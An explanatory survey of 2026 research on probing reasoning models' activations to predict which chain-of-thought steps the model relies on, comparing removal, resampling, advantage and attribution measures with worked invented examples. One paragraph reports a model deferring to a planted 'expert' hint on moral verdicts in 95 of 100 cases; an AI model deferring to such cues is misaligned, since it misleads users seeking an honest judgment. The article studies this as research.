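# Predicting from a model's activations which reasoning steps it will rely on

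## Chains of thought, activations and probes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. This working is usually called a chain of thought, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to a hundred sentences or more of plans, calculations, second thoughts and checks. The chain of thought from a single attempt at a problem is a trace. Some sentences in a trace determine the answer, but the model would have reached the same answer without many of the others. In 2026 several research groups tried to predict which sentences matter by applying small classifiers, called probes, to the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes.

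An invented problem is enough to fix the vocabulary. A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Maria buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she keep? A model might write:

1. I need the total number of pencils first.
2. 7 × 12 = 84.
3. Let me check that: 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, which makes 84.
4. 84 − 15 = 69.

It then gives its answer, 69. Each numbered line is a step, but researchers divide traces into steps of different sizes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues for using sentences, because a sentence is more coherent than a single word and less likely than a paragraph to combine several thoughts. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) also splits traces roughly by sentence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits them at blank lines,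 and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) merges neighbouring blocks until every step has at least 400 tokens. A claim that few steps in a trace matter therefore depends partly on how the researchers divided it.

The model writes one token at a time (a word, piece of a word, digit or symbol) rather than in steps. For each token, it runs a computation through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and puts out an updated one. These vectors are the activations. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, which provided 33 layers of vectors, each 4,096 numbers long. That is about 135,000 numbers for one token, and more than a million for a step as short as the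 second line above.

In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. In the pencil trace, the activations at step 2 reflect the question, step 1 and step 2, but not the check in step 3. So a probe can score a step before the model has written the next one.

A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same beginning can lead to different endings. A rollout is one continuation, sampled from some point in a trace through to a final answer. If the pencil trace is cut after step 2 and the model finishes it 100 times, reaching the correct answer of 69 in 97 of them, the estimated probability of a correct answer from that point is 0.97. Subhnil and colleagues write this estimate as p̂ = (1/K) Σ Y, where K is the number of rollouts and Y is 1 if a rollout ends correctly and 0 if it does not.

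### Training a probe

The procedure is ordinary supervised learning, with activations as the input. Nikankin and colleagues ran five reasoning models on mathematics problems and saved the activations at every step. Because steps differ in length, they averaged each step's activations over its tokens, then joined the averages from all layers into one vector. They labeled each vector "removable" or "important" by deleting steps and checking whether the model still reached the correct answer. They then trained the probe by adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to the labels, leaving the reasoning models' own weights unchanged.

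Nikankin and colleagues tested the probe on 20% of the labelled steps, which they had held out of training, and balanced the two labels so that guessing would score 50%. Held-out testing is important here because a classifier with tens of thousands of inputs can easily memorise its training set. They describe splitting the data by step, which can put sentences from the same trace in both the training and test sets. The probe may then score higher because it was trained on other steps from the same problem. Subhnil and colleagues avoid this by splitting by problem. Nikankin and colleagues also report the best held-out accuracy over 30 passes through the training data, which probably raises their figures a little.

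A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and sums the results. For a step of several tokens, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a version that averages over tokens: score = (1/n) Σ w·x, where x is the activation vector at each of the n tokens and w is the vector of weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds an intermediate layer between input and output, so it can respond to combinations of features and not only to their sum. The standard probe of Nikankin and colleagues is an MLP with 128 intermediate units.

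An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) defines it with two learned vectors, q and v. The score is Σ a·(v·x), where x is a token's activation and its weight a is proportional to exp(q·x), normalized so that the weights sum to one. This helps when only one token in thirty carries the signal and a plain average would dilute it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used attention probes on intermediate reasoning steps to detect how far the model had got in forming its answer.

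### Success, correctness and importance

The same kind of probe can predict quite different things, depending on the labels it is trained on. Research on reasoning has used at least three targets, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Some probes predict whether the whole chain will succeed. Afzal and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used two models and three sets of mathematics problems, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each combination, half of them answered correctly. The probe was right 60% to 76.4% of the time. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model used as a text classifier, on the words of the prompt alone. The probe did better in all six cases.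 It scored 76.4% against BERT's 69.1% on olympiad problems with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 67.1% against 65.5% on Chinese school problems with Mistral-7B.

The probe reads the activations before the model has written any chain of thought, so it can only detect information about the question and how the model processes it. The problem's difficulty is an obvious candidate. On the olympiad problems, giving the probe activations from the end of the finished chain did not help either (75.9%). This kind of probe can help decide how much computation to spend on a problem, but it does not evaluate individual steps.

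Subhnil and colleagues tested this gap directly in October 2026 on the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Their probe for final correctness reached an AUROC of 0.81, meaning it scored a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one 81% of the time. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The difference was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count.

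They then tried to find where a chain went wrong, which is evidently much harder than predicting that it will fail. In some incorrect traces, the chance of recovery, as estimated by rollouts, falls to a tenth or lower after a particular step and stays there. On the larger model, the correctness probe rated 81% of these traces as probably correct. No single probe they tried, including one they trained for this purpose on the smaller model, located the fatal step more accurately than a rule that picks a late step based on the length of the trace. An average of five probes trained this way did beat the rule, but only under one of two training settings.

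Other probes predict whether an individual step is correct. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built one to help a model choose among candidate steps as it works. They generated about 32,000 traces and had a language model that could see the reference answer mark each step as right or wrong. They used DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, for this in one version and the model that had written the trace in the other. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters. Marking the steps cost $200, and training took four GPU-hours.

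The usual tool for judging reasoning steps is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to grade steps from their text. Ni and colleagues compared probes with process reward models on finding incorrect steps written by Qwen3-8B. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method catches more errors with fewer false alarms. Random scoring would average 0.28 over their eight test sets. The best probe averaged 0.60, and the best process reward model, which has about 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.57. The probe's lead came from planning and general-knowledge questions, while the process reward model was slightly ahead on mathematics (0.51 against 0.50). DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, and it agreed with human annotators on about 90% to 95% of steps, depending on the material.

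A step's importance is how much it affects the final answer according to some stated measurement, and a correct step may have little of it. Step 3 of the pencil trace is correct, but the model would very likely have answered 69 without it. Now suppose that step 2 had read "7 × 12 = 74" and the check in step 3 had caught the slip. The answer would still be 69, but it would now depend on step 3. A perfect correctness probe would label step 3 correct in both traces, so its output would not show that the step mattered more in the second. Nikankin and colleagues trained their probes on importance, and this third target is the one that raises the question of what the model relied on.

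### Why predict importance at all

Without a probe, it can be hard to tell from the trace which steps a model will rely on. Du and colleagues give an example from a model's attempt at a competition geometry problem. The model first wonders whether it has made an error in setting up the problem, and later whether the error lies in the coordinates of one point. The two remarks read alike, but in rollouts the first left the probability of the model's eventual answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

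The rollouts in that example measure a step's effect directly. A researcher has the model finish the trace many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then compares the answers. Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts at each sentence. Many rollouts are needed because both estimates are noisy. When the true probability of an answer is near one half, 100 rollouts on each side leave a standard error of about 0.07 on the difference, so a step with no effect will appear to shift the probability by 0.1 or more about one time in six.

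The computation required grows quickly with the length of the trace. In Nikankin and colleagues' runs on HARP, a collection of hard mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B wrote an average of 96.5 steps per trace. At 100 rollouts per step, scoring a single trace takes 96.5 × 100 = 9,650 continuations. This count reuses the rollouts taken after one step as those taken before the next; sampling them separately would nearly double it. A continuation is on average about half as long as the full trace, so annotating one trace means generating the equivalent of about 4,800 full traces.

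The compute required limits these experiments. Bogdan and colleagues based their main analysis on 20 traces from ten problems. Du and colleagues used only 50 rollouts per step and worked mostly with the model's thinking mode off. When it was on, they excluded the roughly one-fifth of traces that had more than 600 steps.

Once trained, a probe can score each step without rollouts. The model has already computed the activations while writing the trace, so scoring a step only requires averaging some vectors and passing the result through the probe's weights. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper on probes trained to predict sentence-level importance, estimates that this takes many orders of magnitude less compute than rollouts and suggests real-time monitoring as one use.

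That comparison leaves out the work of labelling the training data. Ni and colleagues could get their labels for $200 because a language model can judge whether a step is correct by reading it. If the text is a poor guide to a step's importance, labels for importance must instead come from interventions on the model. Labelling only 200 HARP traces by rollouts at the rate above would take almost two million continuations. A probe therefore saves computation only if it is used on many traces beyond its training set and still works on them. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of most commercial models do not have.

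A model's reliance on a step can also be measured without sampling full continuations. Nikankin and colleagues got their labels by deleting text and then forcing an answer, which needs only a few new tokens per trial. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, describes a method that needs a number of forward passes proportional to the number of units in the trace. A single forward pass can process existing text, while a rollout needs a new pass for every token it adds, so this method takes far less computation than sampling 9,650 continuations. However, it estimates each unit's effect on the probability of the later text that the model actually wrote, while rollouts estimate how often the model would have reached a different answer.

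## What makes a reasoning step important

There are several ways to measure how much a step affects the answer, and a step can come out as decisive under one and irrelevant under another. A short trace shows why. Nikankin and colleagues print one in which a DeepSeek model solves a word problem. Chandler wants a 500-dollar bicycle. He has birthday gifts of 50, 35 and 15 dollars, and he earns 16 dollars a week from a paper route. How many weeks must he work? Cut down to six steps, the trace runs:

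1. First, how much birthday money does he have?
2. 50 + 35 + 15 = 100.
3. He still needs 500 − 100 = 400.
4. 400 ÷ 16 = 25.
5. Check: 16 × 25 = 400.
6. So the answer is 25 weeks.

The steps follow the model's own, but all their probabilities and scores below are made up. Suppose the model's only common mistake on this problem is to forget the gifts, divide 500 by 16 and answer 32 weeks.

### Removal

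The simplest test of a step's importance is to delete it and see whether the model still reaches the correct answer, but this shows almost nothing when applied to single steps. Nikankin and colleagues changed one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or overwriting its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the model could still answer correctly. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can usually recover the lost information from other steps. For example, if step 4 is deleted from the bicycle trace, the number 25 still appears in steps 5 and 6.

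They therefore delete many steps together and look for a small set that is enough without the rest. Two conditions define "enough". The first is sufficiency:

Sufficiency(T) = (1/K) Σ 1[answer given x, T, σ = a*]

Here x is the question, T is the set of remaining steps in their original order, σ is a phrase such as "So the answer is" that forces an answer, and a* is the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 if a completion gives a* and 0 otherwise. Nikankin and colleagues sample K = 5 completions and require a score of at least 0.8, so at least four of the five must be correct.

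On its own, this condition would let in the sentence "The answer is 25", which the model can simply copy. The second condition, attainability, rules out steps that the model would have been unlikely to write after reading the question. It uses perplexity (PPL), the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability:

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(o | x)] / [PPL(σa* | x) − PPL(o | x)]

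Here o is the full trace and σa* is the bare answer, given straight after the question. If perplexity is 2 for the full trace, 22 for the bare answer and 4 for the shortened trace, attainability is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. The threshold is again 0.8.

The core subsequence is the shortest T that meets both conditions. A trace of 60 steps has about 10¹⁸ subsets, too many to test, so Nikankin and colleagues use a greedy search. Before searching, they remove every "shortcut" step, meaning any step that is sufficient alone or states the answer outright. They then cut the trace at the earliest point where the steps so far meet both conditions. The part they keep, called the sufficient prefix, excludes the checking that often follows once a model has its answer.

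The search starts from a gradient score, which measures how strongly a small change in one step's input vectors would change the probabilities of the tokens in a later step. It first removes all steps with too little direct or indirect influence on the end of the prefix. It then tries deleting the remaining steps one by one, starting with the lowest score, and keeps a deletion only if both conditions still hold. The search ends when every remaining step is needed, given the others, to meet both conditions, although a different order of deletion might have led to a smaller set.

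For the bicycle trace, suppose that step 4, 5 or 6 alone is enough for five correct completions out of five, because each contains the number 25. All three are then shortcuts. Excluding them removes the sentence announcing the answer, as intended, but also the division that produced it. Steps 1 to 3 together still give five out of five, since the model can divide 400 by 16 without writing out the calculation. Without step 1 it gets four, so the search removes step 1. Without step 2 as well it gets only three, so the search restores step 2. The search always keeps the last step of the prefix, so the core consists of steps 2 and 3. The core could hardly have had only one step, because a step that is sufficient alone is by definition a shortcut.

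The labels for the probes come from this search. Nikankin and colleagues label the steps in the core "important" and those removed in the first stage "removable". They leave the steps removed in the second stage unlabeled, reasoning that importance is a matter of degree and these steps fall in the middle. The unlabeled steps make up about 40% of the prefix for GPT-OSS-20B on HARP.

### Resampling

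Deletion leaves the model with a text that it did not write. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by letting the model write something else in place of the step. They take the distribution of final answers in 100 rollouts from just after sentence S, p(A), and in 100 from just before it, p(A′), where the model must write a new sentence T. They compare the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

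Resampling importance = D[p(A′) ‖ p(A)], where D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

Suppose rollouts of the bicycle problem end in 25 with probability 0.70 from the question alone, 0.90 after step 1, 0.92 after step 2, 0.98 after step 3, and 0.99 after each later step. The other rollouts end in 32. Step 1 moves the distribution from 0.70/0.30 to 0.90/0.10, so its resampling importance is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.10) ≈ 0.15. The resampling importance of step 3 is only about 0.05.

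The model will often write nearly the same sentence again, and such a rollout gives little information about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore add a filter. They convert both sentences to vectors with an embedding model and keep a rollout only if the similarity of T to S is below the median for their dataset. They call the filtered version counterfactual importance:

Counterfactual importance = D[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)]

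The filter can change how the steps rank. After steps 1 and 2, the model might write the subtraction in step 3 in 90% of rollouts. In the other 10%, it loses track of the gifts and reaches 25 only 38% of the time. Step 3 then has a counterfactual importance of 1.77, compared with 0.51 for step 1 if the model opens with the gifts half the time. But the figure for step 3 depends on about 10 of every 100 rollouts. Du and colleagues criticise the filtered measure because few or no different sentences remain when the model almost always writes the same next sentence.

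Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older approach, stopping the model after each sentence and forcing an answer. This can miss a sentence's importance, as in their example of a model working out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five hexadecimal digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of rollouts ending in 19 rises sharply. A forced answer at the same point doesn't reflect this improvement, because the model has chosen a better method but has not yet carried it out.

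In the bicycle trace, the probability that the forced answer is 25 might be 0.05 at the start, 0.05 after step 1, 0.20 after step 2 and 0.95 after step 3. By this measure, step 3 is the most important because it accounts for 0.75 of the 0.90 increase, while step 1 contributes nothing.

### Advantage

KL divergence has no sign. It is high for a step that rescues the right answer and equally high for one that ruins it, and it also rises when probability moves between two answers that nobody cares about. Du and colleagues prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage. Let s be the question and the steps so far, a the next step, and r a reward of 1 or 0 for how the rollout ends. Then:

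V(s) = E[r | s]

Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of success before the step, Q is the probability after it, and the advantage A is Q − V. Success can mean reaching the correct answer, but in most of their analyses it means reaching the same answer as the original trace, whether right or wrong. They call this version self-advantage and use it because it describes what the model did on that occasion. In the bicycle trace, both versions give the six steps advantages of 0.20, 0.02, 0.06, 0.01, 0 and 0.

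A short derivation connects advantage to the filter that Bogdan and colleagues use. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a at this point, and Q′ its average chance of success when it writes something else. Then V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′. Subtracting this from Q gives A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′), so

Q − Q′ = A / (1 − π)

The left side is the gain over a different step, which Du and colleagues call the leave-one-out advantage. For step 3 it is 0.06/0.10 = 0.60. So a step that the model was almost certain to write can have a tiny advantage and still make a large difference compared with its alternatives. Du and colleagues prove the relation but do not test the leave-one-out advantage, because measuring it requires deciding when two sentences count as different.

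A step can be causally necessary and still have zero advantage. Suppose a model evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any point in its trace. A line that works out one part of the expression is causally necessary, since the model might have failed with a different line there. Its advantage is zero because the model was going to write that line or an equivalent one anyway. A step is causally sufficient if putting it in place is enough to produce the answer, whatever else is missing. Step 4 of the bicycle trace is causally sufficient, and its advantage is 0.01.

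Estimating such small differences is hard with the 50 rollouts per step that Du and colleagues ran. Comparing two neighbouring estimates directly would reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts on each side. They therefore assume that the probability of success stays constant for a stretch of steps, then jumps. If it is near 0.70 for 20 steps and near 0.90 for the next 20, each estimate uses 1,000 rollouts and the jump is clear. A changepoint algorithm finds where to divide the trace into these stretches. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can locate a jump at that exact step and the jump has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 in either direction.

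The method's results replicate well. When Du and colleagues chose steps using half the rollouts and tested them on the other half, 97% to 99% of the choices held, compared with 10% to 36% for ordinary step-by-step significance tests. The trade-off is that the method misses some steps. In simulations, it found only about half of the jumps of size 0.15. It also fails when the probability climbs gradually. In simulated traces with a steady rise over five steps, it singled out one of the five 81% of the time, although none mattered more than the others. Du and colleagues estimate that 4% to 13% of real traces contain such climbs, with the highest share when the model's thinking mode is on.

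### Attribution from existing text

The fourth family of measures needs no new text at all. A researcher takes the finished trace, hides one step, and runs the model over the rest to see how much less probable the later steps become. In its simplest form the effect of step i on a later step j is

log p(sⱼ | x, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁) − log p(sⱼ | the same text without sᵢ)

One forward pass without step i shows how that step affects every later step, so a trace of n steps takes about n + 1 passes. AttriCoT (Wei et al.) is a method of this general type.

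Bogdan and colleagues also measure a sentence's importance while leaving the text in place. They block attention, the mechanism through which the computation at one token uses earlier tokens, so that no later token can use the chosen sentence. They then measure how much the model's predictions shift at each later token, and average the shifts within each later sentence. This isolates the chosen sentence's direct effects, whereas a rollout also includes the indirect effects of changing it. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never arises in normal use, which they list as a limitation.

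JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same idea to legal reasoning, but deleted sentences instead of blocking attention. This was a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme whose participants study techniques for interpreting language models. In a drugs case, an early sentence about the legal threshold of 28 grams had a marked effect on a sentence that came 16 sentences later. But both contained the words "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", and they suspect that the model was partly copying its earlier wording. In a trace that keeps restating the same facts, such repetition will produce many strong links that have little to do with inference.

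The bicycle trace has the same problem. Removing step 4 leaves the number 25 in step 5 unexplained, so the later text becomes much less probable. Step 4 would probably get the highest attribution score, although the model hardly needed it to reach the answer.

### Six steps, several rankings

The table shows the invented results. For forced answers, it gives the change in the probability of answering 25. For counterfactual importance, the example has the model writing steps 1 to 4 in 50%, 80%, 90% and 90% of rollouts, respectively. Attribution is the total fall in the log-probability of the later text.

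| Step | Removal | Forced answer | Advantage | Counterfactual importance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan: add up the gifts | deleted | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 2. Gifts = 100 | core | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 3. Still needs 400 | core | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| 4. 400 ÷ 16 = 25 | shortcut | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| 5. Check | shortcut | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
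| 6. States the answer | shortcut | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no later text |

Step 1, the plan to add up the gifts, is the only consequential step by the standard of Du and colleagues, but it is also the only step that the removal search discards. Before the trace contains the sum, the plan makes the model likely to compute it. Advantage captures this effect because it measures how a step changes the course of the reasoning as the model writes. Once the trace contains the sum, the model can answer without the plan, so the plan is discarded by a removal search, which measures only what the model needs in the trace when it answers. Step 4 ranks first only in attribution, which depends on how much of the later text repeats or builds on a step.

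### How many steps matter

Nikankin and colleagues found that the core averaged between 18.0% and 30.8% of the sufficient prefix, across five models and two sets of mathematics problems. The prefix was about a third to two-thirds of the trace. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, that makes the core about 14 steps in a trace of 96.

It is tempting to credit the gradient score with finding these steps. The comparison with a random order of deletion suggests that it contributes rather little:

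| Model | HARP, gradient order | HARP, random order | MATH-500, gradient order | MATH-500, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0% | 26.2% | 30.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 26.4% | 29.7% | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 27.0% | 29.2% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 28.1% | 32.1% | 27.8% | 30.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

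The gradient order gives a smaller core than the random order in nine of the ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The random order does better for OLMo-3 on HARP, but the paper's appendix gives 20.1% for what seems to be the same gradient-order figure, which would reverse that result. An order chosen by a language model from the text alone does worse than the random order in all ten.

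Most of the reduction must therefore come from the repeated testing, which both orders share. The search keeps trying deletions until none succeeds, so almost any order will end with a fairly small set. But two sets of similar size need not contain the same steps. If a trace works out the same quantity twice, either copy may be enough, and the order of deletion determines which one remains. The label "important" then means only that a step belongs to one minimal set that works. The other copy may be labeled "removable" even though the model could have used it just as well.

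These percentages also describe a selected group of traces. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved with its reasoning and usually failed without it. They also discarded any trace that was no longer sufficient once they removed the shortcuts. This left 2,430 of 5,280 HARP problems for GPT-OSS-20B and 726 of 4,886 for the smallest DeepSeek model. For the three DeepSeek models, the shortcut rule alone eliminated about two-thirds of the traces that had passed every other filter. The figures for core size therefore exclude traces in which the steps that contain the answer evidently did something the other steps could not replace.

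Far fewer steps matter by Du and colleagues' standard. With thinking mode off, 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential on held-out problems from five mathematics datasets, and 2.3% on a sixth. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%. These numbers are compatible with a core of 18% to 31%, because a calculation with ten links needs all ten to be present or recoverable, even if the model was certain to write nine of them. The two papers also divide traces into steps of different sizes, and Du and colleagues' procedure misses many small jumps.

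Problem difficulty makes a large difference to whether a response contains a consequential step. Nearly every response on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, had at least one. The proportion was lower on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Du and colleagues expected this because the model's answer to an easy problem is seldom in doubt. They also sorted traces by how the probability of a correct answer changed over the steps. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of traces in which rollouts favoured the correct answer from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on. The share also rose with model size, from 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version to 39% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Much of the improvement therefore came from problems on which the model was likely to succeed from the start, rather than from more frequent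 recoveries.

Wrong answers developed differently. Without thinking mode, only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses favoured their eventual answer throughout, and about half reached it through one sudden jump. With thinking mode on, 59% moved gradually towards the wrong answer and 24% jumped to it. The changepoint method handles gradual shifts worst, so the lower count of consequential steps in thinking mode may be partly due to the method.

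A hint in the prompt can also make individual reasoning steps less consequential. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 personal stories whose writers most readers had judged to be in the wrong, and asked it for a verdict. They then added a sentence saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, and asked again. The model agreed with the expert in 95 cases, compared with 37 without the hint. The share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. It also fell among the stories where the model had given the expert's answer without the hint. The traces still contained many arguments for and against, but in most of them no single step changed the likely verdict by as much as 0.1.

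### Which kinds of step matter

Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence with outsized influence a thought anchor. They had GPT-4o sort every sentence by its function, then compared the average importance of each type. Plan generation ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula") and uncertainty management ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier") had the highest counterfactual importance. Active computation was the most common type, at a third of all sentences, but had lower counterfactual importance.

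Forced answers gave a different order, with active computation having the largest effect. In the bicycle trace, too, the plan in step 1 has the highest advantage but no effect on the forced answer, which depends on the arithmetic. So the finding that plans matter more than calculations depends on how importance is measured. It also comes from a small sample of one model's traces, on problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Success on such problems probably depends mainly on the choice of method.

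A second line of evidence comes from attention. Some of the model's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer, focus on the same few earlier sentences from points throughout the trace. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads. The sentences that receive the most attention from them are mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads, so they seem to play some part in reaching the answer. However, their attention also varies with a sentence's position in the trace, which confounds the comparison between sentence types.

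Du and colleagues used different models and a signed measure, and their results partly agree. In correct responses by Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode, uncertainty management and self-checking were most often consequential. With thinking mode on, uncertainty management and active computation were. In incorrect responses, stating the final answer was most often consequential, particularly without thinking mode. The model had often not been heading for that answer until the end.

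The pattern was different again in the legal cases. JeaniceK and colleagues used 92 synthetic criminal cases and focused on 18 in which the model's verdict varied from run to run. They found that the sentences that most affected the verdict generally recalled facts of the case. They suggest that reaching a verdict depends on combining many pieces of evidence, with less need for a strict plan. This is plausible, but the project was short and the cases were few. Nikankin and colleagues tried to classify the steps in their core subsequences by function but reached no clear result.

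### How far the measures agree

JeaniceK and colleagues found very little overlap between the sentences that different techniques picked out as important. The correlation between the attention a sentence received and its resampling importance was 0.23, which means one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. They contrast this with *Thought Anchors*, which they say reports high correlations.

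*Thought Anchors* reports correlations that are about as low. The correlation between attention from receiver heads and a sentence's effect on later sentences in rollouts was 0.22. The correlation between the blocked-attention and resampling measures averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues stress that this second correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces, and they consider it substantial for noisy measures of partly different things. In both projects, then, the measures are related, but a sentence's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on another.

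It is still hard to judge how much of the disagreement is real. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and rollouts are noisy. The evidence from the legal project is also thin. The overlap was judged by eye, and the project used a model with 8 billion parameters for deletion and one with 70 billion for resampling. The attention analysis seems to have used a still smaller model, for which there were five cases and ten rollouts. But better data would not remove the disagreement in the bicycle example, where every probability is known exactly and the measures still give different steps the highest scores.

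Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Du and colleagues compare removal labels with advantage on the same traces, which is the comparison that matters most for probes. A probe that predicts removal labels well can identify the steps that remain in a minimal set when the model must answer immediately, but it could still miss most of the steps at which the answer was decided.

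## Predicting step importance from activations

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on removal labels, and these probes were right on 80% to 84% of held-out steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers have trained probes to predict how a model responds when someone alters a step, or to predict resampling importance. In each case, the accuracy depends heavily on where the labels came from and which examples were tested.

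### Removal labels

The standard probe of Nikankin and colleagues takes the joined vector of a step's averaged activations, x, and computes

p = σ(w · ReLU(Wx + b) + c)

W and b turn x into 128 numbers, ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero, and w and c combine the results into a single score. The function σ converts that score to p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the step is important.

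The table gives the accuracy of this probe (MLP) and of the simplest one they tried (linear), which averages the activations over layers as well as tokens and takes a weighted sum. The "random order" columns give the MLP probe's accuracy on a different set of labels, a control explained below.

| Model | HARP, linear | HARP, MLP | HARP, random order | MATH-500, linear | MATH-500, MLP | MATH-500, random order |
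|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.0% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 78.0% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 75.6% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 77.8% | 82.5% | 81.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 77.6% | 82.5% | 79.6% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 74.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 75.0% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 78.3% | 82.8% | 77.1% |

Most of the signal seems to be linear. A weighted sum over the joined vector, with no intermediate layer, scored 75.0% to 80.4% on HARP, and adding one raised the score by only 2 to 5 points. An intermediate layer of 16 units did nearly as well as one of 4,096. Small transformers trained on the activations of every token did worse, though they could in principle have found more.

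The researchers run the prefix through the model in a single pass, so the input already contains the later steps when they record the activations. Later steps cannot influence an earlier step's activations, which depend only on the text up to that point, but they affect its label. In the bicycle problem, if a later step repeats the 400, the search may be able to remove the step that first works it out. The probe therefore has to predict the label using only what the model has processed by the end of the step, which is central to Nikankin and colleagues' claim that models encode importance in advance.

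A monitor scoring steps as the model writes them would face a harder task than the probe does. Nikankin and colleagues train and test the probe only on steps from the sufficient prefix, which they can locate only because they know the correct answer. For OLMo-3 on HARP, the prefix excludes about two-thirds of the average trace, including much of the checking and restating that a monitor would also have to score. The prefix also omits the shortcut steps, so the activations seem to come from a slightly edited version of what the model wrote.

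In some randomly drawn examples from GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the probe correctly classified "Let's analyze region." as removable and "Let's compute vectors." as important, although the two sentences look equally uninformative. It is not obvious why the second is needed, but the calculation after it may read too abruptly on its own, which the attainability condition would penalise. The probe also made mistakes in both directions, classifying a completed sum, "26*27/2 = 351", as important when the search had removed it, and "sqrt(3481) =?" as removable when the search had kept it.

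### Controls

A probe with this many inputs could pick up many patterns unrelated to importance, so Nikankin and colleagues ran several checks. When they assigned the labels at random, the probes scored 50% on held-out steps, which is chance level. This also eases the worry that reporting the best of 30 training passes inflated the results, since doing so evidently raised the score on random labels very little.

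Circularity is a more serious concern because the gradient score behind the labels comes from the same model as the activations. A probe might be learning to reproduce the gradient score, even if that score has little to do with the effect of deleting a step. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the search that deletes steps in random order. These probes were 74.9% to 82.6% accurate ("random order" columns of the table). On HARP, accuracy rose for two models and fell for three, by at most 3 points. On MATH-500, it fell for all five, by 2.4 to 5.7 points. The gradient score may account for a little of the accuracy on MATH-500, but not for most of it.

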